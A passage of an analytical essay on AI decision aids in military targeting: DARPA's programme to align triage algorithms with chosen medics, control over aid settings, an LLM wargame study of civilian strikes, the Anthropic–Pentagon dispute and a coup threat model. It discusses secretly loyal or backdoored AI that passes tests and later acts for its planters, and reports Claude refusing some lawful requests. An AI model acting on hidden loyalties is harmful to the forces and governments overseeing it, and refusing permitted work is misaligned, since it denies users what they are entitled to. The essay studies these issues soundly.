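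Speed also doesn't help with questions that have no quick answer. An essay in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical commander, responsible for many deaths, who is about to leave a compound. A strike on him would be lawful, but he is in contact with people who are quietly exploring a ceasefire. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The author doubts that an algorithm can settle the policy question, but still wants AI in the process and thinks it may one day weigh such matters better than people.

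### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In its chapter on the future, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor it. The Straits Times reports that the chapter also says the speed of future warfare and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it.

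The document also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. An appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. The revision includes new material on reducing civilian harm, but doctrine takes a long time to write, so it is unclear whether this material was written with Minab in mind. The newest public version dates from 2018.

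A chapter about the future does not authorise anything, and "actions" could mean several things. An AI that starts a search or sends a drone to take another picture is much less worrying than one that starts an attack. If "actions" includes attacks, the effect of a reviewer shortage depends on whether the force needs the reviewers' approval. Ten reviewers who need 30 minutes for each target can handle 240 of 1,000 nominations in a day. If their approval is required, the other 760 wait, which slows the force down. If they only monitor, and the system proceeds unless someone stops it, the other 760 go ahead without a proper check.

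The Pentagon has since continued in the same direction. On 25 June it announced tools that would continuously scan intelligence and "compress the time it takes to turn intelligence into informed options" for commanders. The tools would not select or strike targets by themselves. The overdue update of Directive 3000.09 might show how the Pentagon intends to use the freedom foreseen in its doctrine.

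## Aids built to decide as a chosen human would

Investigators can establish afterwards that an aid was wrong to label an airliner as a fighter, but some decisions under pressure have no agreed right answer. A medic with two equally wounded patients and room for only one in the ambulance has to leave the other behind, and experienced medics disagree about which to take. Nobody can test an aid for such decisions by counting its correct answers.

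The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, set out the plan for its In the Moment programme in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Researchers would measure the attributes on which trusted decision-makers differ, build algorithms that can take on a given person's attributes, and score how closely each algorithm matches the person. The idea comes from medical imaging. Radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers accept a computer's outline if it falls within the spread of the experts' outlines. The analogy is loose, because an organ has a real edge that all the radiologists are trying to find, while two medics may want different things.

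The programme began with battlefield triage, which means deciding whom to treat first. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), two teams would measure the human attributes, two would build the algorithms and another company, CACI, would run the evaluation. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, expected it to support both fully automated decisions and ones that a human could override. A fully automated version would no longer be a decision aid, because the algorithm would make the formal decision.

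### Measuring how a medic decides

A decision-maker attribute is a lasting tendency that leads people with similar training to choose differently. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used six such attributes, taken from earlier research and interviews with triage experts.

| Attribute | What a person high in it does |
|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Keeps to the rules even when an exception looks sensible |
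| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, status or past actions |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a smaller spread of outcomes, even at some cost to the average |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient instead of switching to a new one |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who acted well or did not cause their own injury |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people |

Researchers cannot observe these tendencies directly, so they infer them from probes, short scenarios that force a choice between two values. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes one probe in which the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Each choice counts as evidence of a high or low level of one attribute, in this case the wish to save as many lives as possible.

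However, a choice can have more than one motive. In a scenario by Hu and colleagues, six casualties reach a field hospital where the medic has only an inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three and leave three to the assistant, or share the care of all six with the assistant. Suppose the first plan gives three patients a 90% chance of survival and the other three a 30% chance, while the second gives everyone a 60% chance. Both plans save 3.6 people on average, but the first has a smaller spread (a standard deviation of 0.95 survivors against 1.2), so the researchers are right to label it risk-averse. But a medic who chooses the second plan may be indifferent to risk and just want to treat everyone alike.

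Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person and scenario, but they used far fewer: about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next. Six probes may not distinguish a medic with a strong preference from one with none. A medic who chooses to save the most lives in 80% of cases would make that choice in four or fewer of six probes about a third of the time. A medic with no preference would make it in four or more just as often.

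### Scoring the match

Cohn and colleagues describe a person by a distribution instead of a single number, because even a medic who usually maximises survivors sometimes does otherwise. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small hump over each answer on the attribute's scale and adds the humps into a smooth curve. They build the same kind of curve for the algorithm and measure the difference between the two with Jensen-Shannon divergence.

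The calculation is easier to follow with only two kinds of answer, high and low. For a decision-maker who gives high answers with probability p, the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answers is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the divergence between a medic with probability p and an algorithm with probability q is

H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment score on which higher is better. These are the scores for a medic who gives high answers 80% of the time:

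| Algorithm's share of high answers | Divergence | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.72 |

An algorithm with the opposite tendency still scores 0.72, so a raw score means little without others to compare it with. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee agreement on individual patients. If the medic and the algorithm each give low answers in 20% of cases, but never in the same cases, they disagree in 40% of all cases.

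### Setting a language model to a profile

Hu and colleagues steered language models with written instructions that define an attribute and describe how a person high or low in it behaves. The model then reads the scenario, gives its reasoning and picks an option. Because a model's answers vary between runs, they added a vote. To set a model to high fairness, they ran it five times under the high-fairness instruction and five times under the low-fairness one, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. An option with two votes under the high-fairness instruction and none under the low-fairness one beats an option with three votes under the first and five under the second. The method therefore picks the option that gains the most votes when the instruction changes from low to high fairness, even if the model usually picks another.

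They tested this on 62 triage scenarios. The first figure in each cell is the share of choices that matched the label when the target was a high value of the attribute, and the second is the share when the target was a low value.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 49% / 51% | 80% / 76% | 83% / 86% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 55% / 46% | 73% / 64% | 81% / 85% |
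| Falcon, 7 billion | 61% / 39% | 58% / 39% | 47% / 49% |

Steering worked well for two of these models and failed for Falcon. All three are small and old, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. The figures also rest on few cases, only three for protocol focus, and the people who wrote the scenarios also assigned the labels. The test therefore shows that a model can follow a definition of fairness, which is easier than imitating a particular medic.

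Steering changed the models' choices in recognisable ways. In a scenario from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief is injured, and so, less badly, is a person who tried to stop him. The unsteered model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse, while the model set to high moral desert chose the other man. In a similar case from Hu and colleagues, a model set to high continuing care kept an armed robber in the ambulance and left behind the shop clerk he had shot. Its response also recommended calling another ambulance, which was not one of the options.

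*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that separates judging the options from choosing between them. The model scores every option on every attribute, and a simple formula then picks the option nearest to the target profile. Suppose a medic is treating a badly wounded soldier when two others arrive with moderate wounds. Profile A values saving the most lives at 0.8 and continuing care at 0.3, while profile B values them at 0.3 and 0.8.

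| Option | Lives saved | Continuing care | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the first soldier | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Switch to the other two | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The distance between A and the first option is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85. An aid set to A switches, and one set to B stays.

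Both choices may be defensible. If the first soldier has a 50% chance of survival with treatment and none without, and each of the others has 90% with treatment and 60% without, then staying saves 1.7 people on average and switching saves 1.8. But suppose the other two are less badly hurt than they look, and each has a 90% chance without treatment and 95% with it. Staying now saves 2.3 people on average and switching saves 1.9, so a medic who wanted to save the most lives would stay. A model that failed to account for this and still scored switching at 0.9 would appear to match profile A but would save fewer people on average. The profile specifies what matters, but the aid still has to predict who will survive, and it can get that wrong.

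Adams and colleagues tested their method on everyday moral questions and on ratings of chatbot answers, with targets that combined up to six attributes. The method chose the right option in 55 to 59% of cases with small models and in up to 68% with a large one, compared with about 50% for random choice. They also found that unsteered models lean towards high values on most attributes, so anyone who leaves an aid at its default setting is also choosing a profile.

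### Whether professionals would delegate

The evaluation measures trust, which *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines as a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to an algorithm. Participants first answer probes themselves. They then read the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers, rate their trust in each, and say whether they would delegate to them. They do not know which decisions came from an aligned algorithm, an unaligned one or a human.

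In an early study, Cohn and colleagues tested 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics on two attributes, saving the most lives and preserving patients' quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either. The researchers then shortened the scenarios, added a standard score for injury severity and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the lives-saved attribute only. They later rescored the same answers against those of a larger reference group and found the link for both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but trying a second method after seeing weak results from the first makes a chance finding more likely, so the result needs confirming with new participants.

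In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Alignment meant that the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant in a similar case. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87, though its correlation with trust was only 0.15 in the larger of two groups and 0.22 in the smaller. The paper also claims that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the algorithm, but its estimates show a larger effect among those who disagreed, and none of these differences is statistically significant.

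The best results come from a study of 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four attributes: whether a medic favours patients not to blame for the situation, favours members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. When participants had to choose between an aligned and an unaligned algorithm, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

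A correlation of 0.22 means alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, which seems hard to reconcile with the 85%. The discrepancy may arise partly because people use the rating scale differently, and a direct choice between two candidates removes those differences. But a forced choice cannot show whether a medic would delegate the decision to either candidate.

The programme's second phase began in April 2025. DARPA had planned to move on to mass casualties, but Kitware, one of the companies that build the algorithms, describes a move to cyber defence and "human-off-the-loop delegation" in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The trade-offs in cyber defence are between keeping data secret, keeping it correct and keeping systems running. A defender who suspects an intruder can disconnect a server, which protects the data but cuts off everyone who needs it. The aim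 is to raise the preference for aligned over unaligned algorithms from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents the same figures as the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a much more ambitious goal. Neither account gives results for cyber defence.

### Doubts about the method

Willingness to delegate is poor evidence that a decision is good. A medic who overrates the chances of badly wounded patients will tend to trust an algorithm that makes the same mistake, and may give a lower rating to one that corrects it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person should weigh an agent's values together with the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it. Calibrated reliance would likewise require knowing how accurate the algorithm is. McVay and colleagues call their goal "AI beyond competence",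 so the programme presents alignment as an addition to competence. That is a fair answer if somebody tests competence separately. The trust studies compared choices with profiles and did not establish how the patients would have fared.

Some profiles are also wrong by any accepted standard. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. A military medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy is breaking the law, yet an algorithm that copies this preference would score well on alignment with that medic.

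Hiding the source of a decision keeps prejudice about machines out of the test, but it also changes what the test measures. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, found that people consider human experts more morally trustworthy than AI but less capable. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, point to evidence that people sometimes judge humans and AI systems by different standards, so an algorithm that acts exactly as a good medic would may still not do what people want from an algorithm. In October 2025, participants in a British trial of DARPA's methods learned only after the exercise that they had been dealing with AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. Dstl had published no results by March 2026. It would be useful to question the same participants again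 once they know that AI was involved.

A profile taken from answers at a desk may not describe the same person under fire. Cohn and colleagues assume that the underlying attribute stays constant and only its expression changes with the situation. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any change in behaviour can count as a new expression of the same attribute. The programme has better evidence from McVay and colleagues, who report that answers to the probes predicted the order in which medics treated and evacuated casualties in a more realistic virtual reality simulation, though they give no figures for how well. Smith and colleagues want trials in exercises with genuine time pressure.

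The attributes may also leave out much of how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about who should receive a donated kidney. The interviewees weighted the patients' characteristics differently, which a profile can represent, but they also reasoned in different ways and used rules of thumb to simplify the choice. Two people with the same profile might therefore decide an unusual case differently.

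Someone must also decide whose profile the aid follows. In most of the trust studies, the algorithm matched the person judging it. Dstl instead imagines an experienced medic's principles guiding less experienced colleagues, and Turek argued against fixed risk values on the grounds that a commander's intent changes from one situation to the next. If an aid follows the commander's profile, the trust results suggest that operators who differ from the commander will trust it less. DARPA set up a separate team to advise on legal, moral and policy questions, but that does not settle who chooses the profile in practice.

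### From triage to threats

Cohn and colleagues write that their methods also apply to rules of engagement. The methods do suit part of a threat decision, because officers who agree on the probability that a contact is hostile may still differ in how they weigh missing a threat against raising a false alarm. Probes that include the probability could reveal each officer's weighting, and an aid could then use it.

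The rest of the method would carry over only if the facts were clear enough that any dispute was about values. In the later triage studies, participants received a score for each patient's injuries, but a ship's crew usually disagrees about what a contact is, which is a question of fact. The captains of USS Vincennes and USS Sides judged the same airliner differently, and only one was right. An aid that imitated either captain's values would still have had to identify the aircraft.

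The profile would also have to work when the decision-maker's own life is at stake and, unlike in triage, an opponent is trying to exploit the profile. An enemy who learned that a ship's aid waits for 80% certainty could keep an attacking aircraft looking 70% hostile until the aircraft was close enough to fire. Checking a profile against real decisions would also be harder than in triage, because emergency staff make triage decisions regularly but few officers have faced a real attack.

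Finally, the force would have to want its officers to make different decisions in the same situation, which rules of engagement exist partly to prevent. If each ship's aid followed its own captain's weights, an airliner could pass one ship safely and be shot down by the next.

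## How control of the system shapes the decisions

Control of a decision aid is the power to set what the aid will show its operator. A person can use that power years in advance and without boarding the ship. For example, whoever enters a captain's profile into a ship's aid affects every engagement in which the crew relies on the aid, and the profile is only one of many things people decide before a contact appears.

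### The levers of control

Most of this power comes from seven levers. Armed forces assign them differently and keep many details secret, so the table shows only who typically holds each one.

| Lever | What it fixes | Who usually holds it | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Which labels a contact can receive | Designer, following the force's specification | The labels on offer |
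| Training data | Which past cases count as hostile | Supplier, or the force's intelligence staff | Almost nothing |
| Alarm threshold | How strong the evidence must be | Headquarters or the commander, or nobody after the factory setting | The alarms, seldom the number behind them |
| Ranking | Which contacts come first | Designer for the formula, commander for the priorities | The order, seldom the weights |
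| Defaults | What the aid assumes until someone enters something else | Designer or headquarters | The label, often with no sign that it is a default |
| Updates | When any of the other settings change | Supplier prepares them, the force installs them | Perhaps a version number |
| Access | Who may use the aid, and for what | Government and supplier, by contract | A refusal or a missing function |

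Operators mostly see the effects of these settings but not the settings themselves. If an aid offers only the labels "hostile", "friendly" and "unknown", an airliner off its usual route will appear as "unknown". An officer who thinks about it can notice that "civilian" is missing, but has no way to notice if the people who labelled the training images counted every armed man as a fighter.

A setting also affects many more decisions than one officer's judgement does. Suppose 40 ships use the same aid and each tracks 1,000 contacts a month. A new threshold that moves 0.5% of contacts across the alarm line will add or remove 200 alarms a month across the fleet. Captains tend to make different mistakes from one another, but if a shared setting is wrong, all 40 ships will misjudge the same kind of contact. A captain who asks a neighbouring ship for a second opinion will then get the same wrong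 answer.

### The argument from control

Many critics of decision aids worry that responsibility ends up in the wrong place. Their worry can take the form of a short argument:

1. Hurried operators lean on what the aid shows.
2. Other people settled beforehand what it shows.
3. Those people seldom answer for the result.
4. So they share in the decision without sharing the responsibility.

The experiments on reliance only partly support the claim that operators rely on the aid. People who could check its advice mostly kept to their own view, and the crew of USS Vincennes overlooked correct data on their own consoles. But control of the system can shape decisions even when operators distrust its advice. An officer who distrusts every recommendation will still look first at the top of the list, and cannot assess a warning that the system doesn't give. The case for this influence is therefore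 strongest for rankings, categories and missing warnings, and weakest for a recommendation that the officer has time to test.

What the aid shows depends on the contact and on the rule, set by people other than the operator, that turns sensor data into a display. The author of a hand-written rule can work out in advance what it will produce for a given aircraft. The people who train a large model often cannot predict its output, which may surprise them as much as it surprises the operator, so it would be odd to say that they decided on it. They did decide to release a system whose behaviour they could not predict, and somebody in the force decided to accept it.

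Investigators often examine a system's settings after an incident, but the people who designed or configured it seldom seem to face personal consequences. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown criticised the missile criteria in the Patriot computer, and General Crist wanted the "assumed enemy" order corrected after the loss of the Iranian airliner. The captain of USS Gettysburg lost his command, while the admiral above him admitted in writing that he had misjudged the risk from worn equipment. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in its system. The published accounts of these cases mention no penalty for anyone who designed or configured a system. Four cases are not many, however, and a supplier may also suffer by losing business.

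*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) discusses two problems of responsibility that can arise here. A "responsibility gap" exists when people and machines share work in a way that obscures who is responsible. This can happen without anyone intending it, as when the factory sets the threshold and everyone assumes that somebody else has reviewed it. "Agency laundering" is the deliberate wrong of distancing oneself from a suspect act by blaming the algorithm, as when a commander sets a low threshold and later says that "the system flagged it".

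Someone who influences a decision can reasonably be called a party to it if they chose the system's setting, a different choice would probably have changed the outcome, and they could have foreseen an outcome of that kind. Influence alone is not enough, because it would make the firm that built the radar screen a party to every decision to fire. The officers who ordered crews in the Gulf to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" seem to meet this test, at least if Admiral Crowe was right that the label mattered more than the crew's mistakes. It is harder to say whether the engineers who left altitude off the large screens meet it, since the operators still had it on their own consoles.

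Holding the people who configure a system responsible does not excuse the operator. Each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people are involved. If a staff officer carelessly sets an alarm threshold and a captain carelessly fires on the alarm, both are fully to blame for their own carelessness.

The law may not apply to everyone who passes the test. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Drinkall quotes, places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That clearly covers a staff officer who picks tonight's targets, but it is much less clear that an engineer who wrote a ranking formula two years before the war was planning an attack. The duty cannot fall on the model instead, because only humans have duties under this law.

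### Have orders always done the same?

An experienced officer may reply that none of this is new. Rules of engagement, standing orders and training have always shaped decisions before a contact appeared, and nobody concluded that the people who wrote the rules had made the decision to fire. The "assumed enemy" label is a good example, since a navy could give that order in writing.

The reply is correct about influence, and it shows that the argument from control is not specifically about computers. But an order normally has three features that a setting may lack. Somebody signs it, so there is a person to ask. The people it addresses read it and know that it applies to them, whereas a weight in a ranking formula takes effect without anyone on the ship reading it. They can also interpret it, so a captain who receives an order written for open war can see that it is a poor fit for a strait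 with many airliners overhead and query it.

These differences come from habit and could disappear. A force could require an officer to sign every change to a threshold and give the captain a printed page of the current settings. It could also write rules of engagement so vague or secret that nobody could identify their effects. The reply therefore works only as a defence of aids whose settings a force treats like orders.

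### Two ships and one update

A thought experiment helps to distinguish authorised influence from hidden influence. Suppose two ships patrol the same strait with the same decision aid, which ranks contacts by a weighted sum of scores for closeness, course and origin. Overnight, a remote update changes the weights on one ship. In the morning, both ships track a light aircraft from a neutral coast and, farther away, an airliner that took off from a hostile country.

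| | Closeness | Course | Origin | Total with old weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Total with new weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Airliner | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Each captain has time to examine only one contact. The captain of the unchanged ship examines the light aircraft, and the captain of the updated ship examines the airliner. Both follow the same procedure with equal care, and neither screen shows anything unusual.

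Suppose first that fleet headquarters ordered the change as a trial, after a warning about aircraft from the hostile country, and told the captain. The change then amounts to an order. He may think it unwise, but he can allow for it by checking the second contact on the list more carefully. If headquarters ordered the change without telling him, it still acted within its authority, but he cannot allow for a change he does not know about. His experience of the old ranking will mislead him, because he has learned that contacts at the top of the list are usually close.

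Suppose an engineer at the supplier changed the weights the system uses to rank threats, to reduce complaints about false alarms, and told nobody. Even if the new ranking is better than the old one, the engineer's influence is hidden, because nobody entitled to decide how the navy weighs threats made this decision. If the new ranking contributes to a disaster, an inquiry may blame the captain for attending to the wrong aircraft.

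A change to the aid is authorised when someone with legal authority over the force approved that particular change, and when those who rely on the aid know of it or can find out. This applies whether the change makes the aid better or worse. The force can still keep the weights secret from the enemy, because it can show them to captains and inspectors without publishing them.

An official with the proper authority might approve the new weights because he hopes for an incident with the hostile country. He could still formally satisfy the rule by telling the captain about the weights and inventing a reason for them. A force should therefore require a written reason, which at least gives other officials something to check. An enemy who tampers with an aid's data or software also has hidden influence, and many of the same checks help reveal it.

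### The model as a setting

When a force chooses a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks) as the basis for its aid, it adopts many settings at once. Drinkall used three commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to test how much that choice might matter.

In each simulation, six unnamed countries faced an air crisis over 14 turns, with the same model playing all six. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Half of the listed actions were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" sites such as railway stations and power plants, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model ran 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, with the scenario otherwise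 unchanged.

| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | About 67% | About 33% | About 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

Llama attacked civilian targets in significantly more simulations than either of the other models. Only Llama and Gemini differed significantly in the average number of these strikes. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use targets, which a force may sometimes lawfully attack.

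In each simulation, six countries chose three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices. Picking at random would produce 42 civilian strikes. Even Llama chose a civilian strike only about 1.4% of the time. However, the strikes were clustered, and each model averaged roughly five in the simulations where it made any. The models apparently differed much more in how often they started to attack civilians than in how many strikes they made once they had started.

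Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks on similar places. These estimates range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with a single question would not have shown this rise, which matters for an aid that keeps revising its proposals during a crisis. The estimates are crude, and Drinkall recommends using them only to compare models.

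The study found little regional bias. The region made no detectable difference to civilian strikes. Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56% more in Eastern Europe. Llama chose 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. No other regional difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With ten simulations per model and region, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias. It also could not detect prejudice against a particular nation, because the countries were unnamed.

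These results don't predict how a military version would behave. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, as Drinkall accepts. No human officers played the same scenario, so the study can't show whether 0.90 civilian strikes is worse than people would do. Newer models have since replaced all three. But the study supports a modest form of its main conclusion, that choosing a model means choosing a profile of legal and moral risk. A procurement official who picks a model for its price or speed also picks that profile, probably without knowing it, and the officer who later reads the model's proposals has nothing to compare them with.

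### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought in court over who may control such systems. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for "lethal autonomous warfare".

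In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept two, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare by itself, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He said the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied at a meeting in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

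On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that someone might use to sabotage or disrupt military systems, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, recounts these events and describes in unusual detail who could do what to a military AI system.

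| Lever | Anthropic | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trains the model, which affects what it refuses | Gives feedback |
| Updates | Supplies a newly trained model to replace the old one | Tests each new model, as cloud providers also do, before approving it |
| The model in use | Cannot access, alter or shut it down | Operates it, partly through contractors |
| Permitted uses | Sets limits by contract but cannot enforce them technically | Writes the prompts, which Anthropic cannot see |

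Anthropic supplied most of this evidence, and the government did not rebut it. The findings contradict a Pentagon memo of 2 March, in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that, two days after writing the memo, Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" about a contract.

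The memo also accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. In a social media post that *Anthropic vs DoW 6: The Court Rules* reproduces, he added that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he would consider an exception for a missile attack that would kill millions of Americans. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the Pentagon had a serious point, because officers with less than half an hour to respond to a nuclear missile should not have to spend any of it phoning a supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*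 reports that Amodei describes the limits as concerning broad areas of use "and not operational decision-making". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so officers who ignored them in an emergency would have risked a contract dispute afterwards.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks. The law that Lin applied concerns an adversary who may sabotage a system. The majority in Washington read the second law as also covering a supplier with good intentions, because it considered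 the question to be "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk this law covers.

Anthropic can shape what a model tends to refuse before delivery, and can train the next version differently, but it cannot reach a model that the Pentagon is running. This distinction between training and use resolves most of the apparent disagreement between the two courts about whether Anthropic can control Claude. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary that favours the Pentagon, reports that the appeal record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments and intercepted messages. Lin's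 order, by contrast, mentions one episode of refusals, at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and says that Anthropic worked promptly to fix it.

Even rare refusals could trouble a commander. If a model refuses one lawful request in 500 and a plan needs 20 requests, about 4% of plans will meet at least one refusal. That is a good reason to test a model thoroughly or buy a different one. But a refusal is the most visible way a supplier can influence a decision. The officer sees it at once and can turn to another tool or a colleague. A hidden bias in how a model ranks targets would give the officer no such sign, and the argument over contract terms did little to address that problem.

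Anthropic's two limits were authorised influence while the contract lasted, by the test from the two ships, because the company stated them openly and the Pentagon had accepted them. That did not oblige the Pentagon to keep accepting them. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, and both sides say so. Judge Lin's interim order in March (2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The dispute was over whether it could also punish the company for refusing. A defence bill before Congress in July would forbid the government to designate a domestic firm for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War summary judgment* (2026).

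The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

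On the same day, Michael said in a television interview that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court papers, so either he was describing other terms or he was exaggerating. He also said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

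### Hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a far more extreme use of the same kind of control. They argue that anyone seizing power by force has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. If AI systems replace enough of those people, a small group that controls the systems will no longer need their consent. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of government, or secretly loyal to someone at the company that built them. In the second case, they might pass every security test and then act for that person once the armed forces depend on them.

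The argument is about AI much more capable than today's aids, especially machines that can act without soldiers. A decision aid still leaves a human to decide whether to fire, which partly preserves the old check that soldiers can refuse. However, that check depends on soldiers knowing what they are being asked to do. Few would agree to fire on loyal troops defending a parliament, but a crew might fire on a contact that its aid had labelled as an approaching missile. The crew that shot down the British Tornado did so because of an honest error of this kind.

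Nobody has shown that any military system contains such a loyalty, and planting one would be hard. The plotters would have to hide it from colleagues and government testers and keep it working through later versions. It would also have to stay dormant until the right moment, although the plotters may not know years ahead what that moment will look like. These difficulties make the danger seem remote for present aids, but they would shrink if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because fewer people would be able to notice it.

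The argument also applies to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but supports neither side. A supplier could hide something in a model that only it understands. A government that insists on a model with no limits beyond the law removes one obstacle to misusing it, and officials planning a coup would not feel bound by the law. The remedies Davidson and colleagues propose include rules on how governments may use AI, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

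### Safeguards

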